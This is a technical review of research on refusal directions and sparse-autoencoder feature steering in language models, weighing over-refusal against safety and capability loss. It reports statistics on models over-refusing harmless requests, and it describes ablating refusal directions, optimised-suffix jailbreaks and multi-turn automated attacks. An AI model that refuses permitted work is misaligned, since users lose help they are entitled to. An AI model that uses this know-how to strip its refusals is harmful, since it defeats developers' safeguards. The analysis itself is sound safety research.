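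These cosines are hard to interpret, because ten of the eleven directions use harmless requests from the same pool of 430 WildGuardMix prompts. As with the vectors of Maskey and colleagues, the shared baseline can by itself produce a cosine of about 0.5. The source of the other requests seems to matter too. The four directions for unfulfillable requests, which come from CoCoNot, have cosines of 0.55 to 0.72 with CoCoNot's harmful-request direction but only 0.13 to 0.31 with the WildGuardMix direction. Both of those comparison directions concern harmful requests, so the style of each dataset probably accounts for some of the gap. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in Qwen3 1.7B, where a plain difference in means picked up the topic of the questions and how recent their subject was.

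Joad and colleagues call the XSTest direction an over-refusal direction, but according to their appendix it runs from XSTest's safe questions to its unsafe ones. They also computed a direction that fits the name better, running from harmless requests that the model answered to harmless requests that it refused. Its cosine with the direction for harmful refusals was only about 0.10. Over-refusal directions from two sources had a cosine of 0.15 with each other, consistent with Maskey and colleagues' finding that over-refusals vary with the task, although one of the two came from only 23 refusals. The steering experiments used eleven directions but neither of these, so the claim of a single knob doesn't cover over-refusal directions in this stricter sense.

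### Why the main comparison ends at 50%

To measure the effect of steering, Joad and colleagues assembled 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests for each model. The unsteered model refused half of each, so the refusal rate on harmful requests and the over-refusal rate on harmless ones both start at 50%. Accuracy, which counts refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones as correct, also starts at 50%. Because the sets are the same size, accuracy equals 50% plus half the difference between the refusal rate and the over-refusal rate.

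The main comparison uses steering strengths that make the models refuse almost everything. On Gemma, all eleven directions gave a refusal rate of at least 92% and an over-refusal rate of at least 93%, with accuracy between 49% and 51.5%. Across the three models, accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%.

Most of this agreement is arithmetic, because a model that refuses everything has refusal and over-refusal rates of 100% and an accuracy of 50%, whichever vector caused it. Every trade-off curve that reaches blanket refusal ends at the same point, so results near that point can't show whether the curves coincide before it. The results do show that nearly all the directions can cause blanket refusal, which random vectors of moderate length usually don't. The direction for incomplete requests is an exception: it left Qwen's refusal rate at 50% and its over-refusal rate at 47%, and raised Llama's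 only to 65% and 70%.

### Comparing the curves at moderate strengths

Joad and colleagues also report Gemma's rates at lower strengths. The table gives the refusal rate followed by the over-refusal rate for six of the directions.

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% |
| Help with crimes | 95% / 22% | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% |
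| Harmful requests (WildGuardMix) | 95% / 25% | 97% / 59% | 100% / 99% |
| Humanizing requests | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% |
| Unsupported requests | 89% / 22% | 91% / 38% | 95% / 69% |
| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% |

At a strength of 30, over-refusal ranges from 38% to 82% depending on the direction. This doesn't prove that the curves differ, because the advice direction might have reached the same points as the others at a lower strength. A fair comparison would look at over-refusal at equal refusal rates. Here the refusal rate never falls below 89%, so nearly all the variation is in over-refusal, and with only 100 harmful requests, a difference of a few points in the refusal rate could be chance.

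The figures also don't fit the starting point of 50%. If both rates began there, a strength of 10 would have raised the refusal rate to about 94% on average and cut over-refusal to about 23%. That would be a much better result than the trade-off Joad and colleagues describe, and it would be odd for vectors that push towards refusal to reduce over-refusal. These runs more likely started from different rates. The corresponding results for Llama start at 44% and 26%, and their accuracy figures don't match their refusal rates.

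A second experiment on Gemma gives better evidence because its results fit the stated starting point and cover the middle of the range. For each category, Joad and colleagues picked the ten sparse autoencoder features that differed most in how often they activated on refused harmful requests and on answered harmless ones. They averaged these features' directions and added the result to the model's activations. The table compares settings with roughly similar refusal rates.

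| Feature-based direction | Strength | Refusal rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 10 | 69% | 48% |
| Humanizing requests | 30 | 70% | 59% |
| Unsupported requests | 60 | 71% | 65% |
| No determinate answer | 30 | 77% | 59% |
| Inappropriate topics | 30 | 77% | 49% |

At a refusal rate of about 70%, over-refusal ranges from 48% to 65%. The direction for inappropriate topics does better on both rates than the one for unsupported requests, with 6 points more refusal and 16 points less over-refusal. These gaps are among the widest across 33 settings, so part of them may be due to chance. But Wollschläger and colleagues found that the choice of direction changes the trade-off curve, which makes a real difference more likely. Joad and colleagues write that the curves "remain distinguishable at moderate strength". Their evidence supports a similar trade-off for most directions,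 but not the "nearly identical" one described in their abstract.

On Llama, some feature-based directions don't fit a single trade-off curve. At a strength of 1.2, the direction for help with crimes made the model refuse 98% of harmless requests but only 59% of harmful ones, so accuracy fell to 30.5%. With the XSTest direction at a strength of 1.0, the model refused 87% of harmless requests and 97% of harmful ones. On a single curve, a setting that makes the model refuse more harmless requests can't also make it refuse fewer harmful ones, so these two settings must lie on different curves.

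Stronger steering also sometimes reduced Llama's refusals of harmful requests. With the feature-based direction for incomplete requests, the refusal rate fell from 97% to 77% as the strength rose from 1.0 to 1.2. Joad and colleagues report that both refusal rates rise steadily, but this holds only for Gemma, not for Llama. Garbled replies might explain some of the drop, if the grader didn't count them as refusals, but they wouldn't explain why Llama still refused 95% of harmless requests.

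### The same rate, different refusals

The directions differ more obviously in the reasons the model gives for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the humanizing direction said that it is not a person and can't act in the real world. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said that it couldn't understand the question. The harm-related directions produced replies about crime and morality.

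To measure this, Joad and colleagues steered each model on 25 harmful requests per direction and had a language model sort the replies by the reason given. With the directions for humanizing and unsupported requests, Gemma cited a lack of ability in every refusal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it treated the request as unclear in 76% of refusals. The harm-related directions mostly produced safety reasons, but this is weaker evidence, because the model already refused these requests before steering and probably cited safety for many of them.

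The pattern was less regular in the other models. Under the humanizing direction, safety remained the most common reason for refusal in both Llama (48%) and Qwen (64%). Qwen refused all these requests without steering, but the direction for incomplete requests made it stop refusing 60% of them.

These differences affect what the refusal rate means. Joad and colleagues graded replies with WildGuard, a classifier that matched the human consensus on 96.3% of the XSTest replies on which three annotators agreed, and the majority label on 89.5% of all replies. The annotators often disagreed about replies that asked for clarification, which WildGuard tended to count as refusals. A model that declines to help with a theft can therefore have the same refusal rate as one that claims not to understand the question. The two vectors might also produce the same over-refusal rate on harmless questions,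 even though one would make the model accuse the user and the other would make it ask for more detail.

The differences in wording could come from the topics of the requests used to compute each direction. To test this, Joad and colleagues rewrote requests to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic, then recomputed the directions. When they rewrote harmful requests as requests beyond the model's abilities, the number of refusals citing a lack of ability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites meant to invite safety refusals raised the number citing safety by only 4 to 7, and two other rewrites had no measurable effect. One large effect out of six shows that topic isn't the whole explanation, but it is weak evidence for their conclusion that the directions *primarily* track the reason for refusing.

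### Removing a direction is a harder test

If all the directions controlled the same mechanism, whether added or removed, removing any of them should reduce refusals in general. Joad and colleagues tested this for each direction on more than 200 requests that the model normally refused, including harmful and unfulfillable ones. The table shows the share of refusals that disappeared when each direction was removed.

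| Direction removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the eleven | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| Mixed direction, as reported in the main text | 81% | 70% | 87% |
| Equal mixture of all categories, average of five samples | 46% | 38% | 35% |

Adding any of the eleven directions to Gemma makes it refuse almost everything, but removing one usually has almost no effect. The model's ordinary refusals therefore don't depend on most of these directions.

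Joad and colleagues attribute the success of the mixed direction to a core that all kinds of refusal share. However, the figures in their main text are much higher than their detailed results for an equal mixture. The Gemma and Llama figures match the best of five directions from a more selective mixture, and the Qwen figure matches a direction from WildGuardMix alone. Another WildGuardMix direction removed only 12.5% of Qwen's refusals. The choice of requests within a dataset can therefore matter more than covering every kind of refusal. Mixing still helped on Gemma, where even the average equal mixture did far better than any single category.

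Another test suggests that safety refusals and refusals of unfulfillable requests are partly separate. After Joad and colleagues ablated one safety-derived direction in Gemma, at most 15% of refusals remained in each harm-related category, compared with 34–45% in the four other categories.

### A shared core and a specialised tail

Joad and colleagues attribute the similar effects of different directions to the features they share. Using sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on Gemma, they ranked the features for each of the eleven categories by how much more often each one was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. They then compared the top 1,000 features from each category. Most of these features, which they call the core, appeared in many of the lists, while a smaller tail appeared in only one or a few.

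They report that all eleven lists have 878 to 893 features in common, depending on the layer. Their counts for pairs of lists rule this out, because all eleven lists can't have more features in common than any two of them do. At layer 20, the lists for CoCoNot's harmful requests and XSTest share only 767 features. By the same reasoning, all eleven lists share at most 787 features at layer 9 and 731 at layer 31.

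Even the corrected overlap may overstate how much the mechanisms share. Most categories use the same pool of harmless requests, so a feature that is rarely active on that pool can rank high in all of them. Few features are active on any one token, so a list of 1,000 from a single token position may also include many that are almost never active in either group, and their order would have little to do with refusal. The overlap among the ten features used for steering would be a better test.

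The features in the tail are easier to connect to particular refusals. One responds to requests to draw scenes and portraits, and another to requests for stock tips tied to a date. Features in the core have less stable interpretations. GPT-4 labelled one of them "Commissioned public-harm communications" when given examples from all the datasets, but "Unsupported modality request" when given only CoCoNot requests. The feature may respond to both, but GPT-4 could only describe the kinds of request in the examples it was given.

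There is better evidence that the directions share many features. Joad and colleagues rebuilt each direction from the strengths of its top-ranked features, and the rebuilt directions had an average cosine of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. If the main features overlap as much as the lists suggest, the directions are different mixtures of a common set. Adding any of them would then strengthen some of the features that lead to refusal, while the less widely shared features would affect the reason the model gives.

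### Ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, reduced the problem of differing datasets by using closely matched pairs of prompts. They studied three reasons to abstain, mainly in Qwen3 4B. For ambiguity, they paired, for example, a question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out with a clear version that specifies the 2006 film. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real novel with an invented one, and for safety, they replaced a harmful task with an ordinary one. They computed a direction for each reason from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others.

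Adding each direction in the middle layers made the model abstain on more questions that it should have answered, and subtracting it reduced justified abstention. Random vectors had no clear effect. Directions from matched pairs had larger effects than directions from separate datasets, which may be partly because the test used the same kind of matched pairs.

The cosines between the most effective directions were only 0.09 to 0.19, far lower than most in Joad and colleagues' study. The directions came from slightly different layers, which could lower the cosines somewhat. Son and colleagues, in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, also used matched requests but found cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 between the knowledge and safety directions at the layer where they aligned best. Their 213 sets of requests match topic and wording across the two kinds of refusal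 as well as within each pair, so both directions may include similar changes in content. Estimates of how much two refusal directions share therefore depend heavily on the requests, and possibly on the model.

Itai and colleagues also found that steering along the safety or knowledge direction changed abstention for all three reasons, while steering along the ambiguity direction changed knowledge-related abstention but not safety-related abstention. This seems to be evidence against a single axis. But the unsteered model abstained on every harmful request in the test, so those requests may be so far above the threshold for abstaining that a small amount of steering can't change the outcome.

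The safety direction's effect on questions the model can't answer is more worrying for developers. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction, the model invented an actress for a film character who doesn't exist. Without steering, it had identified the character as unfamiliar. Subtracting a safety direction to reduce over-refusal could therefore make a model more likely to fabricate answers, and a test that only measures refusals of harmful and harmless requests would not detect this.

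### What the single knob is

In the earlier toy model, steps along harm and along alarm gave the same trade-off curve because both raised the same sum. The same holds for any model that refuses a request when w·x, a weighted sum of the entries of the request's activation x, is above a threshold t. Steering adds αr to x, which changes the sum to w·x + α(w·r). The extra term is the same for every request, so steering has the same effect as lowering the threshold from t to t − α(w·r).

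Steering then never changes the order of the requests, so all vectors with a positive w·r give the same trade-off curve and differ only in the strength needed to reach a given point on it. If w·r is 0.8 for one direction and 0.2 for another, the second needs four times the strength for the same effect. This would explain why Gemma's directions for unfulfillable requests need more strength to reach blanket refusal than its harm-related ones. It also fits Wang and colleagues' finding that one dimension is enough to control safety refusal.

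The shape of the curve depends only on how well the unedited model's sums separate harmful requests from harmless ones, even if the model represents harm, alarming wording and missing information along separate directions.

Real models only roughly follow this rule. Their later layers are not linear, so the same vector can affect two requests differently, and the results for Llama show that deviations from the rule can be large. But to the extent that there is one knob, it results from adding a fixed vector to every input, so it doesn't show how many quantities the model represents. Ablation can reorder requests, as it did in the toy model, and so can a rule that steers only some requests.

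## Turning up a refusal feature in a sparse autoencoder

A difference-in-means vector can encode the topic and wording of the requests used to compute it, as well as refusal. A single sparse autoencoder feature might represent refusal alone, in which case a developer could turn it up to make the model refuse more harmful requests without affecting anything else. O'Brien and colleagues tried this on Phi-3 Mini. The model refused many more harmful requests, but it also refused many more harmless ones and became much worse at exam questions and arithmetic.

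### Finding feature 22373

O'Brien and colleagues trained autoencoders on every sixth layer of the model and kept the one for layer 6, which reproduced the activations far more accurately than the others. They then asked the model to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, and it refused. Their candidates for a refusal feature were the 52 features active on at least two tokens of that reply.

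They tested each candidate feature by clamping it to a fixed strength. The autoencoder doesn't reproduce activations perfectly, so they also added back the part it missed. Passing activations through the autoencoder without clamping anything changed accuracy only slightly, from 68.8% to 66.5% on MMLU and from 82.5% to 85.7% on GSM8K. Any large loss of accuracy under steering must therefore come from the clamp.

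The search used 250 requests from the WildGuard test set, which contains both plain requests and ones framed as role-play or hypotheticals. Most candidate features had little effect on refusal. Clamping feature 22373 to 12 had the largest effect, raising the refusal rate from 57.5% to 97%, so O'Brien and colleagues used it in their main experiments.

This selection method favours features that make the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. Feature 22373 also raised the over-refusal rate from 5.8% to 65%, which narrowed the gap between the refusal and over-refusal rates from 52 percentage points to 32. A search for the widest gap would have picked the runner-up, feature 20528, which raised the refusal rate to 84% and the over-refusal rate to only 18%, widening the gap to about 67 points.

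### The exchange rate

On the full WildGuard test set, the unsteered model refused 58.3% of harmful requests and 6.0% of harmless ones. Clamping feature 22373 to 10 raised these rates to 90.7% and 40.6%, and clamping it to 12 raised them to 96.0% and 68.4%. The table shows the changes in percentage points. The exchange rate is the rise in refusals of harmless requests divided by the rise in refusals of harmful ones.

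| Change | Refusal | Over-refusal | Exchange rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 22373, unsteered to 10 | +32.3 | +34.6 | 1.1 | −10.2 |
| Feature 22373, 10 to 12 | +5.4 | +27.7 | 5.2 | −22.6 |
| Feature 20528, unsteered to 12 | +20.8 | +13.4 | 0.6 | −11.3 |
| Safety system prompt | +11.2 | +12.1 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| System prompt with attention steering | +33.3 | +50.4 | 1.5 | −12.5 |

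Part of the jump from 1.1 to 5.2 is a ceiling effect, because a model that already refuses 90.7% of harmful requests has few left to refuse. Clamping the feature at 10 made the model refuse 78% of the harmful requests it had been answering and 37% of the harmless ones, so it was fairly selective. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 made the model refuse 57% of the harmful requests it still answered and 47% of the harmless ones, so this second step was barely selective.

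O'Brien and colleagues describe clamping the feature to 10 as the best balance between refusal and its drawbacks. Whether it is depends on how much more a developer cares about harmful answers than about wrongful refusals. If one request in a hundred is harmful and the test rates carry over to real use, clamping to 10 would stop 32 more harmful requests out of every 10,000 requests and wrongly refuse about 3,400 more harmless ones. The actual number of wrongful refusals would probably be lower, since some of WildGuard's harmless prompts, unlike everyday requests, imitate attempts to get around refusals. A developer could also steer the model only on requests that a classifier flags as unsafe.

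Feature 20528 has a better exchange rate than feature 22373, but it also stops at a lower refusal rate, where the exchange rate is better. The refusal rates for the two features converge at high clamp values, so the features may lie on much the same trade-off curve. Clamping both features to 12 at once gave a refusal rate of 98.8% and an over-refusal rate of 90.3%, and MMLU accuracy fell to 26.0%, about the level of guessing.

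O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the strength of feature 22373 instead of setting it to a fixed value. In principle this is more selective, because it has the largest effect where the feature is already most active. But on XSTest, a factor of 250 raised the over-refusal rate from 21.6% to 55.6%, while the refusal rate fell from 90.5% to 88.5%. The refusal rate had little room to rise, but this result is no evidence that the feature is much more active on harmful questions than on similar harmless ones. The same factor cut MMLU accuracy to 43.7%, so the feature must also be somewhat active on ordinary exam questions.

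### Compared with a prompt and with attention steering

The simplest alternative is a system prompt that tells the model to be responsible and to keep refusing if a user insists. On WildGuard, this prompt had the same exchange rate as clamping feature 22373 to 10 and barely reduced accuracy, but it raised the refusal rate by only a third as much. A weaker clamp might also have had a better exchange rate, so it would be fairer to compare the two methods at equal refusal rates. On XSTest, the prompt raised the over-refusal rate to 55.2%, compared with 36.4% for the clamp at 10 and 45.6% for the clamp at 12.

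Attention steering makes some of the model's attention heads give more weight to a chosen part of the input, here the safety prompt. With 64 heads steered, the model refused 91.6% of WildGuard's harmful requests, about the same as with the clamp at 10. Clamping the feature gave the better trade-off at this refusal rate, because its over-refusal rate was 40.6%, compared with 56.4% for attention steering, and its MMLU accuracy was 2 points higher.

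The comparison on longer conversations is much less reliable. O'Brien and colleagues used an automated attacker that starts with innocent questions and leads up to a harmful request over as many as ten turns. The attacker succeeded in 55.9% of conversations with the unsteered model, 32.6% with the feature clamped to 12 and 29.4% with the system prompt. But when they ran the same system prompt again as a baseline for attention steering, the attacker succeeded in 71.2% of conversations. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. Because the result for the same prompt shifted by about 40 points between runs, these figures can't be used to rank the methods.

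### Why exam scores fell

The steered model scored lower on benchmarks because it gave wrong answers, not because it wrongly refused questions. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in its answers, since these would also earn no marks, and found none. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than any other, although the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters.

Accuracy also fell in subjects that aren't sensitive. With the clamp at 12, it fell from 89% to 41% in marketing, compared with a fall from 81% to 27% in world history, where questions about wars and atrocities might activate a refusal feature. It fell by only 5 points in college mathematics, where the unsteered model's score was already low, at 35%. GSM8K accuracy fell from 82.5% to 70.0% with the clamp at 10 and to 35.6% with the clamp at 12.

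The loss grows faster than the quadratic curve that Wolf and colleagues' theory predicts. MMLU fell by 10.2 points at a clamp value of 10, so if the loss were proportional to the square of the clamp value, it would be 14.7 points at 12. The measured loss at 12 was 32.8 points.

A weak clamp can counter a narrow type of attack with little loss of benchmark accuracy. Attacks that append an optimised string to a harmful request, as in Arditi and colleagues' test on Qwen, succeeded on Phi-3 Mini 53.8% of the time. Clamping features 22373 and 20528 to just 4 cut this to 13.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 2. O'Brien and colleagues give no over-refusal rate for this setting, so the trade-off between blocking attacks and refusing harmless requests is unknown.

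### The philosophy feature

O'Brien and colleagues suggest in their abstract that refusal features may be "more deeply entangled with general language model capabilities" than researchers had thought. If that entanglement were the reason for the lower scores, turning up a feature unrelated to safety should lower them less.

Another test amplified feature 216, which makes the model talk about Western philosophy whether or not it is relevant. When someone asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the steered model brought up Kant and the self beyond appearances. It also credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Amplifying this feature could reduce benchmark accuracy even more than amplifying the refusal feature.

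This is a good reason to doubt that the loss is specific to safety. Philosophy and refusal have little in common as subjects, but both clamps push the activation a long way in one direction, and later layers may work poorly on activations unlike any that occurred in training. The comparison is also reasonably fair on size, because the autoencoder's feature directions all have length one, so the same clamp value moves the activation about equally far for any feature that is normally weak. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from this test that the losses reflect the limits of feature steering in general, which fits poorly with their abstract.

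The philosophy feature is a weak control because it is only one feature and isn't entirely separate from refusal. It was among the 52 features active in the Molotov cocktail refusal. In the search on 250 requests, clamping it reduced the refusal rate from 57.5% to 34% and raised the over-refusal rate from 5.8% to 30%, perhaps because the grader counted some philosophical digressions as refusals. Testing dozens of features with no link to safety, along with random directions, would show whether clamping refusal features harms performance more than average. The philosophy result makes a large extra harm less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

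### A different balance of costs in Llama

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, again with an autoencoder for layer 6, and describe the results as similar. Steering has the same kinds of drawbacks in both models, but in very different proportions. The table shows results for the better of the two Llama features they tested.

| Clamp value | Refusal rate (WildGuard) | Over-refusal rate (WildGuard) | MMLU | GSM8K |
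|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4.0 | 84.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

In Llama, the exchange rate is only 0.3 up to a clamp of 1.5, with a small loss on MMLU and none on GSM8K. Up to a clamp of 2.5 it is 0.4, still much better than in Phi-3 Mini. Arithmetic performance then collapses while over-refusal is still fairly low. Lost capability therefore limits how far this feature can be turned up in Llama, whereas in Phi-3 Mini over-refusal is already high at the first chosen clamp value.

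The main results probably contain a copying error that hides this difference. They give Llama's over-refusal rate on XSTest as 60.65% at a clamp of 2.5, which is exactly the GSM8K accuracy in the same row. The appendix gives 8.00%, the same rate as without steering, which fits the rates of 6.8% and 9.6% at the neighbouring clamp values.

### Tolerable strengths in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) studies social bias and political opinion rather than refusal, using a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and a much larger dictionary with millions of features. The researchers steered with 29 features, adding each one's direction at strengths from −20 to 20, and measured accuracy on MMLU and a set of medical research questions. Accuracy stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell steeply outside that range. These units aren't comparable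 with the clamp values for Phi-3 Mini or Llama, but the pattern of a tolerable range followed by a sharp decline is the same.

Steering within that range still had effects that wouldn't be expected from the features' labels. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased a gender bias score by 10% and an age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature for immigration itself changed it by only 3.9 points. A developer who checked only general knowledge, using MMLU, would have missed these effects and judged the settings safe.

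Turning up some features had the effects their labels suggest. Turning up one for considering multiple perspectives reduced bias scores in all nine categories tested, without lowering accuracy on the same questions. But in preliminary tests, prompting had effects about as strong and specific as steering. Anthropic lists several sources of imprecision, including that accuracy estimates were noisy because they came from ten sampled answers per question, and that steering affected how the model processed the question as well as its reply.

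Anthropic concludes that the contexts in which a feature is active may not match the effect of turning it up. Researchers had been choosing features mainly by those contexts, so some of the drawbacks of feature steering might come from choosing the wrong features.

### Choosing features by what they do

Later work supports this explanation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score, for how well its associated words match the text that activates it, and an output score, for how well they match its effect on the model's output. In Gemma 2 models, features with high output scores steered much better, while those with only high input scores were fairly ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the target concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) likewise found that selection matters. They used labelled forum posts to match features of Gemma 2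 9B to topics, and tuned the strength separately for each feature. On a benchmark that scores whether a reply includes a given concept, stays fluent and follows the instruction, steering with these features came close to a light form of fine-tuning, though prompting still did better.

Neither of these results concerns refusal, but *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025) tested it along with several other tasks. Their method records which features are active while the model writes its replies and, at each layer, picks the feature whose strength correlates best with success, which for harmful requests means refusing. It sets each chosen feature's steering strength to its average strength in successful replies, so the edit stays within a range the model produces by itself. O'Brien and colleagues had instead turned up one feature at one layer, to a value they found by trial.

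The table shows how scaling these strengths up and down affects Gemma 2 2B. The harmful requests come from HarmBench, a collection used to test safety training, and the harmless ones from XSTest. The row for a quarter of the default strength comes from the project page for *CorrSteer* (2025).

| Strength, relative to default | Refusal rate | Over-refusal rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
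| 0.25 | 51.4% | 5.3% | 52.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

At the default strength, steering lowers MMLU accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 9 to 10 points at the settings that O'Brien and colleagues highlight for Llama and Phi-3 Mini. The increase in over-refusal hasn't shrunk in the same way. The refusal rate rises by 14 points and the over-refusal rate by 19.5, or 1.4 points of over-refusal for each point of refusal. That ratio is 0.6 over the first quarter of the strength, while the last half-step before the collapse adds 15 points of over-refusal without raising the refusal rate.

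Setting feature 22373 to 10 raised Phi-3 Mini's over-refusal rate on XSTest by 15 points and its refusal rate on WildGuard by 32, an exchange rate of about 0.5. The newer method does no better than the older one in the available comparison, though exchange rates from different test sets are only roughly comparable.

Over-refusal on XSTest rises ninefold in Cho and colleagues' own sweep, although they write that it stays low and that the gain reflects "targeted safety improvement, not indiscriminate refusal". Their main results show an unchanged score on XSTest, but that score seems to come from features selected for XSTest itself, so it is little evidence about the features that raised refusal on HarmBench. They also correctly call the default strength Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other setting is at least as good on every measure and better on one. No steering and half the default strength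 are Pareto-optimal too.

The size of the safety gain is also uncertain. Averaged over five runs, the method raised the refusal rate on HarmBench by 27 points, to 73.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points across runs. The run in the table gained only 14 points. Cho and colleagues attribute this variation to the small sample of 108 requests.

The small drop in MMLU scores is also weaker evidence than it seems that steering preserves accuracy. The method steers only from the last token of the prompt onwards, so it affects very little text when the model answers with a single letter. At twice the default strength, the model becomes incoherent, according to the project page, but still scores 49.9% on MMLU, so the test would miss milder damage to longer answers. Arithmetic would be a better check, since it suffered most in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, but the sweep doesn't include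 it. When Cho and colleagues selected features specifically to improve GSM8K, average accuracy fell from 54% to 40% and varied widely between runs.

The method also produced some refusal in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no safety training. Its refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 0.7% to 17.9%. When asked about stealing enriched uranium, the steered model replied that it didn't know and wasn't a nuclear physicist. This looks more like a claim of ignorance than a judgement that the request is harmful. It resembles the refusals that Joad and colleagues produced with directions for requests beyond a model's abilities.

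### Would a larger dictionary help?

Feature 22373 comes from one small dictionary at one layer, which is the strongest reason not to generalise from it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary might contain finer features and allow more precise steering. For example, steering a feature for refusing violent requests might not make the model refuse questions about Python processes.

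But finer features can also make selection harder, because larger dictionaries tend to split one concept over several features, and any single feature may carry only part of it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) shows that taking only the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice for steering. Features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the target behaviour often steer about equally well, so adding them may recover what the top features miss.

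*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) gives a more direct reason to doubt that size is what matters. Penalising large weights during training roughly doubled the success rate of steering, even though about 90% of the features stopped being active. The paper attributes the improvement to removing weak or redundant directions that would otherwise interfere. Even with the penalty, the correlation between how interpretable a feature was and how well it steered was only 0.14, up from 0.06.

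How well a feature steers also depends on its layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that in a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the selected features at layer 20 failed to respond at any strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. O'Brien and colleagues chose layer 6 because their autoencoder reproduced its activations best, but it may not be the best layer to steer. All the models steered in these refusal experiments date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters, so the trade-offs could be quite different in current systems.

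## Steering only some inputs

When O'Brien and colleagues clamped their refusal feature to 10 on every request, Phi-3 Mini's refusal rate rose from 58.3% to 90.7% and its over-refusal rate from 6.0% to 40.6%. Conditional steering applies the edit only to requests that a detector flags as harmful. If the detector is accurate, the model would keep most of the extra correct refusals and avoid most of the wrongful ones. Other methods edit along a direction specific to over-refusal, or let the size of the edit depend on the activation, without making a yes-or-no decision about each request.

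### What a detector could gain

Suppose a detector flags 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of how the model handles a request. Clamping only on flagged requests then gives a refusal rate of 0.9 × 90.7 + 0.1 × 58.3 = 87.5% and an over-refusal rate of 0.05 × 40.6 + 0.95 × 6.0 = 7.7%. Compared with clamping on every request, correct refusals fall by 3 percentage points and over-refusals by 33.

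In practice, the requests that mislead the model probably mislead the detector too. The table splits each kind of request into an easy and a hard group. The group figures are invented, but they average to the rates above.

| Requests | Share of their kind | Refused, unsteered | Refused, always steered | Detector fires | Refused, steered if detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain | 50% | 95% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
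| Harmful, disguised | 50% | 21.6% | 82.4% | 81% | 71% |
| Harmless, ordinary | 90% | 2% | 35% | 2% | 3% |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 10% | 42% | 91% | 32% | 58% |

The overall rates are 84.9% and 8.2%, only slightly worse than before. But the model refuses 58% of the harmless requests with alarming wording, up from 42% without steering. A developer who tested only ordinary harmless requests would see almost no downside.

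The overall rates can't get much worse than this as long as the detector's error rates hold. At worst, the model would have refused the 10% of harmful requests that the detector misses only with steering, and the refusal rate is 80.7%. The over-refusal rate can't exceed 11.0%. Both limits assume that steering never turns a refusal into an answer. They also depend on the mix of requests, since a detector with a 5% false alarm rate on everyday questions could have a much higher rate on XSTest.

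To be useful, a detector that reads the model's activations must also catch harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer. Latent Guard failed this test when Mishra and colleagues compared it with the models' own refusals.

### Adding refusal when a condition is met

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced an early method of this kind in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. The method uses a refusal vector to change the model's behaviour and a condition vector to determine when to apply that change. To compute the condition vector, they collected activations for 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and took the direction along which the combined set varied most. While the model processes a request, the method measures how closely the activation at one layer aligns with this vector. If the result is on the chosen side of a threshold, it adds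 the refusal vector as the model generates each token of its reply. A search over layers and thresholds finds the combination that best separates the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones.

They tested the method on seven models, using 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table gives the refusal rate followed by the over-refusal rate for five of the models.

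| Model | Unsteered | Always steered | Conditionally steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% / 0% | 100% / 96.4% | 90.7% / 2.2% |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1% / 5.2% | 93.3% / 89.6% | 86.2% / 6.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% / 3.0% | 84.4% / 80.6% | 86.7% / 3.2% |

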